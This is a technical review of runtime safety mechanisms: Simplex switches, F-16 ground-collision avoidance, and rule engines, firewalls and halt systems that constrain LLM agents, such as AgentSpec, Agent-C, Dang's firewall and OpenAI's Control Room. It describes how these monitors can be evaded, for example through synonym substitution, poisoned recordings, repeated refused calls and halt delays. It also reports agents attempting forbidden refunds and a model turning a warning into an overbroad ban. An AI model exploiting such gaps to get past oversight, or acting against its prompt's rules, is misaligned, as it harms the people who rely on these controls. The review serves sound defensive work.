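| 20 m/s | 0 | −5.0 m/s² | −5.0 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and designers can adjust this through α. Doubling α to 2h would reduce the braking at 18 m/s from 2.9 to 0.8 m/s², but the vehicle would have to brake harder later. At 20 m/s, full braking stops the vehicle only at the obstacle itself, so a filter for a real vehicle must also allow for delay.

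Finding h is the difficult part. The gap d alone won't work, because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust until it was too late. The filter also picks the closest command only for that instant, without accounting for whether the vehicle will still complete its task.

Hobbs and colleagues compared switches and filters in a simulation of a vehicle approaching a wall. Both kept the vehicle safe in similar regions, and the filters were slightly more cautious. They warn that a switch can chatter, or flip rapidly between controllers, which wears out machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the system is well clear of the boundary.

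*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), by contrast, lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters and presents Simplex as an alternative for systems with little computing power. Both problems are plausible. A filter's output is smooth in theory, but a real filter recalculates it at intervals from noisy measurements, which could cause chattering.

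### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The strongest evidence that a backup can save lives comes from the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

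In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

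AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Although both organisations helped develop the system, these cases are more convincing than most safety statistics because an unconscious pilot can't pull out of a dive. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

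Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so the potential benefit of preventing these crashes was large.

### Evidence from learned controllers

The evidence for learned controllers is weaker and comes mainly from simulation. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) tested Simplex with neural networks. In classic Simplex, the learned controller stays disabled after a handover until someone turns it back on, and it learns nothing from its mistake. Phan and colleagues instead return control automatically and retrain the network while the backup is in charge. Meanwhile, the network keeps proposing actions, and a simulation calculates what they would have done.

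Their first test used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, crossing a field of 12 obstacles. The backup took over if the rover's next move would leave it unable to stop at least 0.2 m from an obstacle. The backup then braked the rover, turned it to a safe heading and drove it until the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. That is about twice the distance that would trigger the backup at top speed, and this margin prevented constant switching between the two controllers.

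The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting positions:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Retraining made the network much safer, but it failed in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed the backup. Training and testing also used the same obstacle positions.

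In a separate experiment, they trained networks to balance a pendulum. Networks that learned only from safe replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, while networks penalised for each unrecoverable action never proposed one. Penalties helped the *Snake* agents less, probably because those tests counted collisions rather than the penalised actions.

In 2026, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* describes other tests in which an AI system performed missile-evasion manoeuvres within the aircraft's structural and handling limits. These flights demonstrate skill but provide little evidence for runtime assurance.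 Lockheed Martin's account of the intercepts mentions no backup controller, and a flight that stays within limits doesn't test what would happen if the AI tried to exceed them.

Several researchers want similar protection for robots driven by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that a filter for harmful language can't detect physically unsafe movements, since a harmless-sounding instruction can lead to a dangerous action. They recommend checking each action against physical constraints and blocking unsafe commands during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using Simplex, which lets the learned controller carry out its suggested movements only while the safety check allows it.

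These are arguments for a design and carry less weight than the F-16's record. A fast filter could help when a person enters the workspace after a slow model has chosen a path. Such a filter would be easiest to build for hazards the robot can measure, such as an arm moving too fast or too close to a table. Protecting a fragile object is harder because, as *Physical AI* notes, an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain.

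### Wrong measurements and wrong models

Every proof in this section assumes that the system's state is known exactly. If the braking vehicle's range sensor can be wrong by 5 m, a reading of 40 m may mean a gap of only 35 m. The highest safe speed then falls from 19.0 to 17.7 m/s, so the vehicle travelling at 18 m/s should already be braking.

A margin helps only if the error stays within it. Feng and colleagues warn that attackers can feed false signals to laser scanners and satellite navigation. If the learned controller and the safety check use the same sensor, one false reading can cause errors in both. Auto GCAS monitors the equipment it depends on, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If a supporting component has failed, it won't start a recovery, which leaves the pilot without automatic protection.

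The model of the vehicle can also be wrong. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², stopping from 18 m/s takes 57.6 m. A switch still set for 5 m/s² would let the vehicle continue with a 40 m gap. Even if the backup braked immediately, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

Designers can allow for such errors by adding an unknown disturbance w to the model and requiring the barrier condition to hold for every w within stated limits. If those limits form a shape with flat sides and corners, the filter needs to check only the corners. As with shields, the filter intervenes more often when it allows for larger disturbances.

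### Needless takeovers

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single unnecessary recovery.

A 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would be unnecessary. The developers decided to count a takeover as a nuisance if it happens more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller margins but gives less protection.

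The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

### Hazards with no safe fallback

A backup controller must be able to reach a safe state from the point where it takes over. Phan and colleagues' second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the device can't take insulin back. The backup can only switch off the pump, so it has to act before the harmful dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed unrecoverable doses in all 1,000 test runs at first and in none after retraining. However, the simulation used a simple model of the patient and gave the controller complete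 information about the patient's state.

Escaping one hazard can also lead to another. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross into forbidden airspace, separate backups may avoid the ground first and break the airspace rule. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Auto GCAS doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, because any sudden manoeuvre would be dangerous then.

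Sometimes a danger appears too late for the backup to prevent a collision. If a child steps into the road 20 m ahead of the vehicle travelling at 18 m/s, the backup can only reduce the impact speed to about 12.6 m/s. To stop in time, the vehicle needed to be going slower. If parked cars or fog limit its view to 20 m, it can guarantee to stop for a stationary obstacle only at 13.2 m/s or less.

Designers therefore have to specify both the conditions in which a system may operate and its emergency response. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which emphasises defining those conditions, detecting when the system has left them and triggering a safe fallback. Under this approach, the vehicle in fog would slow down before anything appears in the road.

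## State machines and rule languages for language-model agents

Most of the refund agent's tool calls are harmful only if made at the wrong time. Paying a refund is routine once the shop has checked the customer's identity and approved the claim, but a payment made before then may go to a thief. The shop can restrict the order of calls with a state machine, which lists the calls allowed at each stage, or with rules about which steps must come before others.

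### A transition table for refunds

The simplest version is a table that the gateway checks before each call. Each cell gives the state that follows if the call succeeds, and a failed call leaves the state unchanged.

| Current state | Check identity | Approve refund | Pay refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request received | Identity checked | Refuse | Refuse |
| Identity checked | No change | Refund approved | Refuse |
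| Refund approved | No change | Refuse | Refund paid |
| Refund paid | No change | Refuse | Refuse |

In every state, the agent may also message the customer or pass the case to a person.

Suppose a customer wants $30 back for a faulty kettle. The agent checks the customer's identity, the customer database confirms it, and the state becomes "identity checked". The agent then requests approval, the shop's approval service grants it, and the state becomes "refund approved". The gateway now lets the payment through and records the refund as paid.

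Another customer writes that the manager has already approved $900, and the agent tries to pay immediately. The state is still "request received", so the gateway rejects the call and returns the name of the missing step. The customer's message can't change the state because only results from trusted tools can.

As well as checking the sequence of calls, the gateway has to keep a separate state for each order and check that the payment matches the approved amount and recipient. If the table tracked only the conversation, the agent could get approval for the $30 kettle and then pay $900 for a television. The shop can write all this by hand, without solving a game as a shield does, because each forbidden call is itself the violation.

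### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as an attempted bank transfer, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task.
- The check is a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, which must all be true for the rule to apply.
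- The enforcement is the response. The software can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider.

In one example, an attempted transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. For the refund agent, a payment could trigger a rule that stops the agent if approval is missing. The software evaluates the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Stopping the agent is a firm limit, but asking the model to reconsider leaves the decision with the learned policy.

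Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Excluding two categories in which the agent wrote harmless code instead of following the instruction, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Most of the remaining misses were programs that could leak information indirectly, for example through their timing. The rules flagged only 3 of these 25 programs. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 17% harmless and let them run.

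Without rules, a simulated household robot completed between zero and 79% of the hazardous tasks in each of ten categories. With AgentSpec's rules, it completed none of them, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not listed as safe to wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. AgentSpec also prevented traffic violations in all eight scenarios for a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model.

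These tests compared the rules only with having no rules, and Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested. The results therefore show that the language can express these hazards, but not that its users would anticipate them. Each check takes under 3 milliseconds, and the agents take 10 to 25 seconds per task, although waiting for a user's answer can take much longer.

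### Agent-C's logical rules

A rule about identity may depend on earlier calls, their results and the current contents of a database. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C whose rules can refer to all three. Its "before" rule would express the approval requirement like this:

for every time t: pay(order) at t ⇒ approve(order) at some t′ < t, with result "yes"

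Other rules can require a call to happen later, or place a condition on every use of a tool. Agent-C checks each call while the language model is still producing it:

1. The model generates a tool name and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any database facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
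4. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules.
5. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can go back to the tool name and choose differently from there. Commercial models don't provide enough information about their probabilities for this, so Agent-C has to prompt them again from the start.

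Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the rules so far, it still does after any call Agent-C allows. The proof assumes the database lookups are right and no other process changes the tools' data. Rules about later events get weaker protection. If the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because the agent could still close that file later. An agent that tries to finish without closing the file gets an error, but Agent-C can't make it do so. A shield is stricter, because it requires the agent to have a way of satisfying the rules whatever the environment does.

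The tests used τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The baselines were AgentSpec and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent is following a written policy. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the rules.

| Model | Guard | Retail: rules followed | Retail: success | Airline: rules followed | Airline: success |
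|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
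| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the theorem, so the success rates are more informative. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that, across both sets of tasks, Agent-C raised success from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, since an agent that completes a task by breaking a rule gets no credit. The comparison with AgentSpec also depends on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for AgentSpec.

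In each setting, the Agent-C evaluation added 17 tasks in which a user pursued a forbidden goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 5 of the 17 retail tasks (29.4%) without a guard and in none with Agent-C. In one case, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase, and the model attempted it even though its prompt prohibited this.

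The main drawback of Agent-C was that it was slower. Ordinary tasks took Qwen3-32B an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard. Prompting again from the start was less effective than going back to the tool name, and for the smaller Qwen3-8B it lowered retail success from 42.1% to 36.5%.

### ProbGuard's predictions

Sometimes no single call breaks a rule until it is too late. A household robot may safely turn on a stove and safely leave the kitchen, but the risk of fire grows the longer it stays away. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to intervene earlier by predicting where a run is heading. They use a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. It works as follows:

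1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, and decides which combinations are unsafe. Each combination is a state.
2. The agent performs the task 30 times while software records the states.
3. The software counts the moves between states and turns the counts into probabilities. For the household robot, it adds one to the count of every physically possible move, so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.
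4. During operation, a program calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
5. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Suppose the refund agent reached "identity checked" 18 times in the recorded runs. It requested approval 15 times and tried to pay without approval 3 times. After adding one to each count, the estimated chance of an unapproved payment is 4/20, or 20%. If nothing can go wrong after approval, the chance of staying safe is 80%, so the monitor would intervene at θ = 0.9 but not at θ = 0.7. A transition table would do better here because it would block the unapproved payment. Prediction is more useful for hazards like the stove, where each step is harmless on its own.

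The household tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94%, but it also cut completed tasks by 82%. A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so the predictions helped only modestly at this setting. Warnings gave a much better balance, cutting unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%, but they work only if the model acts on them.

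In all seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor warned before the violation. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

Thirty recorded runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. The researchers calculate that keeping the error in the predicted probability within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task. Even that guarantee would assume that the next state depends only on the current one. In their comparison with AgentSpec, they report a 12% saving in the text the model had to process, but not which system prevented more harm. With stored results, each household check took less than 50 milliseconds, while driving checks took about 100.

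### Dang's behavioural firewall

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues showed that short sequences of operating-system calls could characterise a program's normal behaviour, so that unfamiliar sequences might reveal an attack. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, applies this idea to tool calls. The firewall, called Praetor, builds its transition table from recorded runs:

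1. The developer records the agent at work in a clean environment, where no attacker can plant instructions.
2. For each call, the software notes the tool and up to three calls before it. Each combination is a separate state.
3. It discards states with too few recorded transitions, by default fewer than three.
4. It learns limits on the data in each call. A number must fall within a slightly widened version of the recorded range. Text must be close in meaning to recorded text or match a list of exact values.
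5. During operation, the firewall blocks any call that has no recorded transition or whose data falls outside the limits.

For example, a support agent might always read a ticket, write a summary and then send an email. If a planted instruction makes it try to send an email straight after reading the ticket, the firewall blocks the call because no recorded run contains that sequence.

Dang tested the firewall on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. In three structured workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.8% under Aegis, a firewall that checks each call separately. Across all five scenarios, the attack success rate averaged 5.6%, which implies about 11% in the two less structured ones. Each check took 2.2 milliseconds, and the firewall caused 2.0% of legitimate tasks to fail.

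In another test, the limits on order blocked all but 14 of 1,000 attacks assembled from pieces of normal runs, and the limits on data stopped those 14. But with so few cases, the true success rate of attacks that follow a permitted sequence could be as high as 23%. When attackers replaced words with synonyms, 18% of their attempts got past the limits based on meaning. Dang therefore recommends exact lists for sensitive values, such as the addresses an agent may email.

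The method assumes that the recorded runs contain no attacks and that the agent has one narrow job. If an attacker tampers with the recordings, the firewall will treat the attack as normal behaviour.

### How regular agents are

A firewall of this kind is practical only if agents tend to repeat the same sequences. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, examined this in twelve public datasets of agents that fix software, browse the web, operate computers and serve customers. Their state machines had between 7 and 43 states, which seems simple for agents built on large language models.

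However, the method determines the size of the machines. Cho and colleagues create one state for each kind of step, such as "search" or "edit", plus a starting state. Their datasets contain between 6 and 42 kinds of step, so the machines must have between 7 and 43 states, and an agent that chose its tools at random would produce a machine of the same size.

Other results are better evidence that the steps follow a regular order. Knowing the previous step reduced uncertainty about the next one by 51% to 68%. The machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that Cho and colleagues held out, and rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps. In customer-service tasks, one machine built from four language models' runs fitted all four models. This suggests that the available tools, tasks and prompts largely determine the order of steps, so a learned table might still work after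 a change of model.

But the same machines did not reliably detect a missing step. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single step from a run, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset. The refund agent's table is meant to prevent this kind of error, such as a skipped identity check. Dang's firewall checks up to three previous calls instead of one, which should help, although nobody has compared the two on this test.

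How closely a run fit the machine also predicted success no better than chance. Cho and colleagues built the machines from both failed and successful runs, so the machines describe what agents usually do, whether or not it works. Adding details such as how often a run visited each state and how many errors occurred there made failures much easier to predict.

### Written and learned rules

The four designs differ most in how they treat a sequence that nobody anticipated.

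| Design | Source of the rules | Unfamiliar sequence | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Written by people | Allowed unless a rule forbids it | Under 3 ms per check |
| Agent-C | Written by people | Allowed unless a rule forbids it | About 147 s per task with Qwen3-32B |
| ProbGuard | Unsafe states from people, probabilities from runs | Depends on the predicted risk | Up to about 100 ms per decision |
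| Dang's firewall | Learned from clean runs | Blocked | 2.2 ms per call |

People can write rules for events that have never happened, and these rules can contradict the agent's usual behaviour. If the refund agent skipped the identity check in every recorded run, a table learned from those runs would permit the mistake, but a written rule requiring the check would forbid it. However, people have to think of a hazard before they can write a rule against it, whereas Dang's firewall can block an attack that nobody has imagined.

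Language models can also write the rules, but the rules sometimes don't match the requirement. In one case, OpenAI's o1 turned a warning about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring.

For the refund agent, the best approach is probably to write the few rules that must always hold and use recorded runs to flag unusual behaviour for a person to review. No experiment has compared all four designs on the same tasks, so this judgement is based more on how they work than on their scores.

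### Mistakes between the guarded calls

A gateway that checks only payments can't correct earlier mistakes in the conversation, such as steps taken in the wrong order. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 54.0% of the requirements in τ²-Bench's telecom policy concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in its airline and retail policies. Fixing a phone, for example, may involve diagnosing the fault, telling the customer what to change and checking the result, with no call that alters the customer's account.

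Kang and colleagues' system turns the whole policy into a graph of steps. Before each reply, a language model determines how far the conversation has progressed and generates an instruction for the agent's next step. The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all four attempts. In telecom, the success rate was 19.3% with no guard, 20.2% with a guard that checked only account-changing calls, and 61.4% with the graph. In retail, all three rates were between 59.6% and 61.4%.

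On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the system succeeded on 67.5% with the graph but only 35.0% when the same language model used the policy's original text. The system guides the agent but doesn't guarantee that it follows the policy, because the language model can misjudge the agent's progress, and an agent that immediately repeats a refused call can get it through.

### Harm that follows the rules

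A transition table can require an identity check and approval before a refund, but it can't detect lies. A customer who lies about a broken kettle can still complete both steps and receive the refund, though a spending cap would limit the loss. Similarly, a rule can require a summary before each email and restrict the recipients, but the email may still contain false or private information.

The monitor may also lack a fact it needs to distinguish a safe call from a harmful one. Suppose a customer opens two chats about the same order, and a separate copy of the agent handles each. If each gateway tracks only its own chat, both may reach "refund approved" and pay. Sharing the order's state isn't enough if both gateways read it before either records a payment. Agent-C's proof excludes this situation by assuming that no other process changes the data. The payment system can prevent a double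 payment by checking for an earlier refund and recording the new one in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Legitimate work sometimes needs an order that the designer didn't foresee. For example, a bank may return a refund a week after it was sent because the customer's account is closed. The case is still marked "refund paid", so the gateway blocks a second payment. The shop can add a transition back to "refund approved", triggered by the bank's notice and not by the customer's word. A learned table is especially likely to block such cases, because they may be too rare in the recorded runs to survive the discarding step. Until someone adds the missing transition, the agent must be able to pass the case to a person who can make the payment.

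## Limiting what an agent can commit to

"Commitment" has two meanings for an agent. An agent is committed to a plan if it keeps pursuing that plan, for example by retrying a refund that failed. Too much of this wastes money, and it can continue after the reason for the plan has gone. An agent makes a commitment to others when it binds its owner, for example by paying a customer or ordering from a supplier, which can create a debt that nobody can cancel. A commitment limit is a cap that software outside the policy enforces on either kind of commitment.

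### When to give up a goal

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a partial plan to which someone has committed, and that beliefs and desires alone can't account for it. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), expressed this in logic by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a compact version. An agent has a persistent goal p, for a reason q, if:

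- it believes that p is not yet true,
- it wants p to become true, and
- it keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

For the refund agent, p might be "the customer has the money" and the reason q might be "the customer still wants a refund". Cohen and Levesque call a commitment without such a reason "fanatical", because the agent would carry on even if the customer changed their mind. An expiry date can also be part of q.

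*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a separate attitude alongside belief and desire, and describes three strategies for keeping an intention. The examples assume that the customer's bank account has closed.

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Retries the payment indefinitely |
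| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or stops believing that success is possible | Stops once it accepts that the account has closed |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals | Also stops if the customer withdraws the request |

In their logic, the single-minded rule for an intention to bring about φ is:

INTEND(A◇φ) ⇒ A[ INTEND(A◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇φ)) ]

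Here A means "in every possible future", E "in some possible future", ◇ "eventually" and U "until". An agent can also mix strategies, for example by being open-minded about its goals but single-minded about methods. It can then change its goals but doesn't keep reconsidering how to reach them.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that an agent eventually drops every intention. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. But the theorem guarantees actual success only if the agent's beliefs are true. An agent that wrongly believes a refund went through can drop that intention without breaking the commitment rule, even though the customer hasn't been paid.

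These rules are hard to enforce on a learned policy because they depend on what the agent believes, and a neural network contains no list of beliefs for a gateway to read. A limit outside the policy has to use facts that software can observe, such as the time elapsed, the number of calls made or the money spent.

Giving up is more complicated when others depend on the agent. Levesque and colleagues use the example of two drivers in a convoy, where one leads until the other knows the way home. If the second driver recognises a street and turns off without warning, the first may stop and search. Under their definition of joint commitment, a member who privately learns that the goal is complete or impossible must make sure the other member knows. A time limit that silently stops the refund agent would break this rule and leave the customer waiting, so the surrounding software should notify the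 customer or a member of staff.

### Deadlines and interruption

Operating systems can stop a program, but *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that they treat termination as an event and cannot represent what is gained by continuing or lost by stopping. For an agent, the loss depends on when it is stopped. If a shop stops its refund agent after it has accepted a returned kettle but before it has paid, the customer has neither the kettle nor the money, and a person or another system has to finish the case.

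OpenAI now runs a halt system across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in a research job. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job.
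2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored copies of these permissions take time to update. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

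This limits execution, so it works whether or not the model complies. However, it takes effect only after a person or a monitor notices a problem, and it doesn't undo what the model has already sent. An agent that paid one $50 refund per second could pay out $1,750 in 35 seconds. A spending cap would limit that loss even if nobody noticed the problem.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft applies to Microsoft's in-house models (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026) and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

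Under the code, an agent should drop an intention, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, when the people in charge withdraw it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Doing so could make compliance more likely but not guarantee it.

### Average limits and hard limits

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to limit what an agent spends. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost cₜ to each step and a limit d on the expected total. The agent has to solve:

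maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d

A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The training program raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below, which moves the average cost towards d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam and colleagues, 2017) brought such limits to deep reinforcement learning.

The limit applies to the average over many runs, and single runs may exceed it. Suppose the shop limits goodwill refunds to an average of $100 a day. A policy that pays nothing on 99 days and $10,000 on the hundredth meets this limit exactly. For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality gives the most that an average can promise:

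P(total cost ≥ a) ≤ d/a

The chance of paying out $2,000 or more in a day is therefore at most 100/2,000, or 5%, which still allows about 18 such days a year. The average is also only an estimate from training and can change when customers behave differently.

A hard limit applies to every run. The gateway keeps a running total C and allows an action of cost c only if C + c ≤ B, where B is the limit. The total starts at zero and no permitted action can take it above B, so it never exceeds B, whatever the policy has learned. (A shield's violation budget is different again, because it limits the probability of breaking a rule.)

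Because the hard limit is absolute, the gateway refuses even a deserving customer who arrives after the money has gone. If the policy can observe the remaining balance, it can learn to keep some back. The two kinds of limit also work together. The average limit shapes how the agent spends in training, and the hard limit caps spending on the worst day.

### Charging for what nobody can recover

A simple cap limits only the dollar amount, but two commitments of the same size can carry very different risks. A company loses little if it can cancel a $15,000 order for a small fee, while a signed contract for $15,000 may bind it to pay the full amount. Many companies also run several agents, and a separate cap on each doesn't limit their combined commitments.

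Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose charging every action for the loss that would remain after all refunds, cancellations and repairs. This loss is uncertain, so the charge c(e) for an action e is a high percentile of it. At a 95% confidence level, the remaining loss has a 95% chance of staying within the charge.

The charges go into ledgers, which are nested. One ledger belongs to the agent, another to the workflow it is part of, and a third to the whole company. Each has a budget B for a set period, such as a day. An action passes through these steps:

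1. **Identify.** A trusted registry classifies the action from the tool and the service it would call, so a compromised agent can't describe a final transfer as refundable. If the registry can't tell which class an action belongs to, it applies the most expensive one that might fit.
2. **Reserve.** The software checks that reserved + committed + c(e) ≤ B in every ledger on the path. If so, it reserves the charge in all of them in one uninterruptible step. Otherwise it refuses the action or refers it to a person.
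3. **Confirm or cancel.** If the action goes through, the reservation becomes a committed charge. If someone cancels the action, or reverses it successfully, the software releases the charge.

The single step stops two agents from spending the same remaining budget, just as it stops two chats from paying the same refund.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler give the example of a company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a trading day. When an alert about rising supplier prices reaches all fifty, each has a good reason to buy immediately.

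The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so it loses 25%. The 95th percentile of the loss is 52%. The charge for a $15,000 order is therefore 0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800, and

$250,000 / $7,800 ≈ 32.05

So 32 such orders fit, and the ledger rejects the next one even though the agent proposing it is well within its own cap. On average, the company loses 32 × $3,750 = $120,000 on these orders, or 48% of the limit.

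The limit of 32 orders would be exactly right if every order lost the same percentage. If the losses were independent, it would be too cautious, because large and small losses would partly cancel out and about 59 orders would stay within $250,000 with 95% probability.

In the simulation, order values varied around a median of $15,000. During a burst of 50 steps, the alert raised each agent's chance of proposing an order from 0.05% to 5% per step, so an agent could buy several times. The table shows the average loss as a multiple of the company's limit.

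| Agents | Separate caps only | With the shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With fifty agents, separate caps let losses exceed the limit in all 300 runs. The ledger kept losses within the limit in every run, though this result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%.

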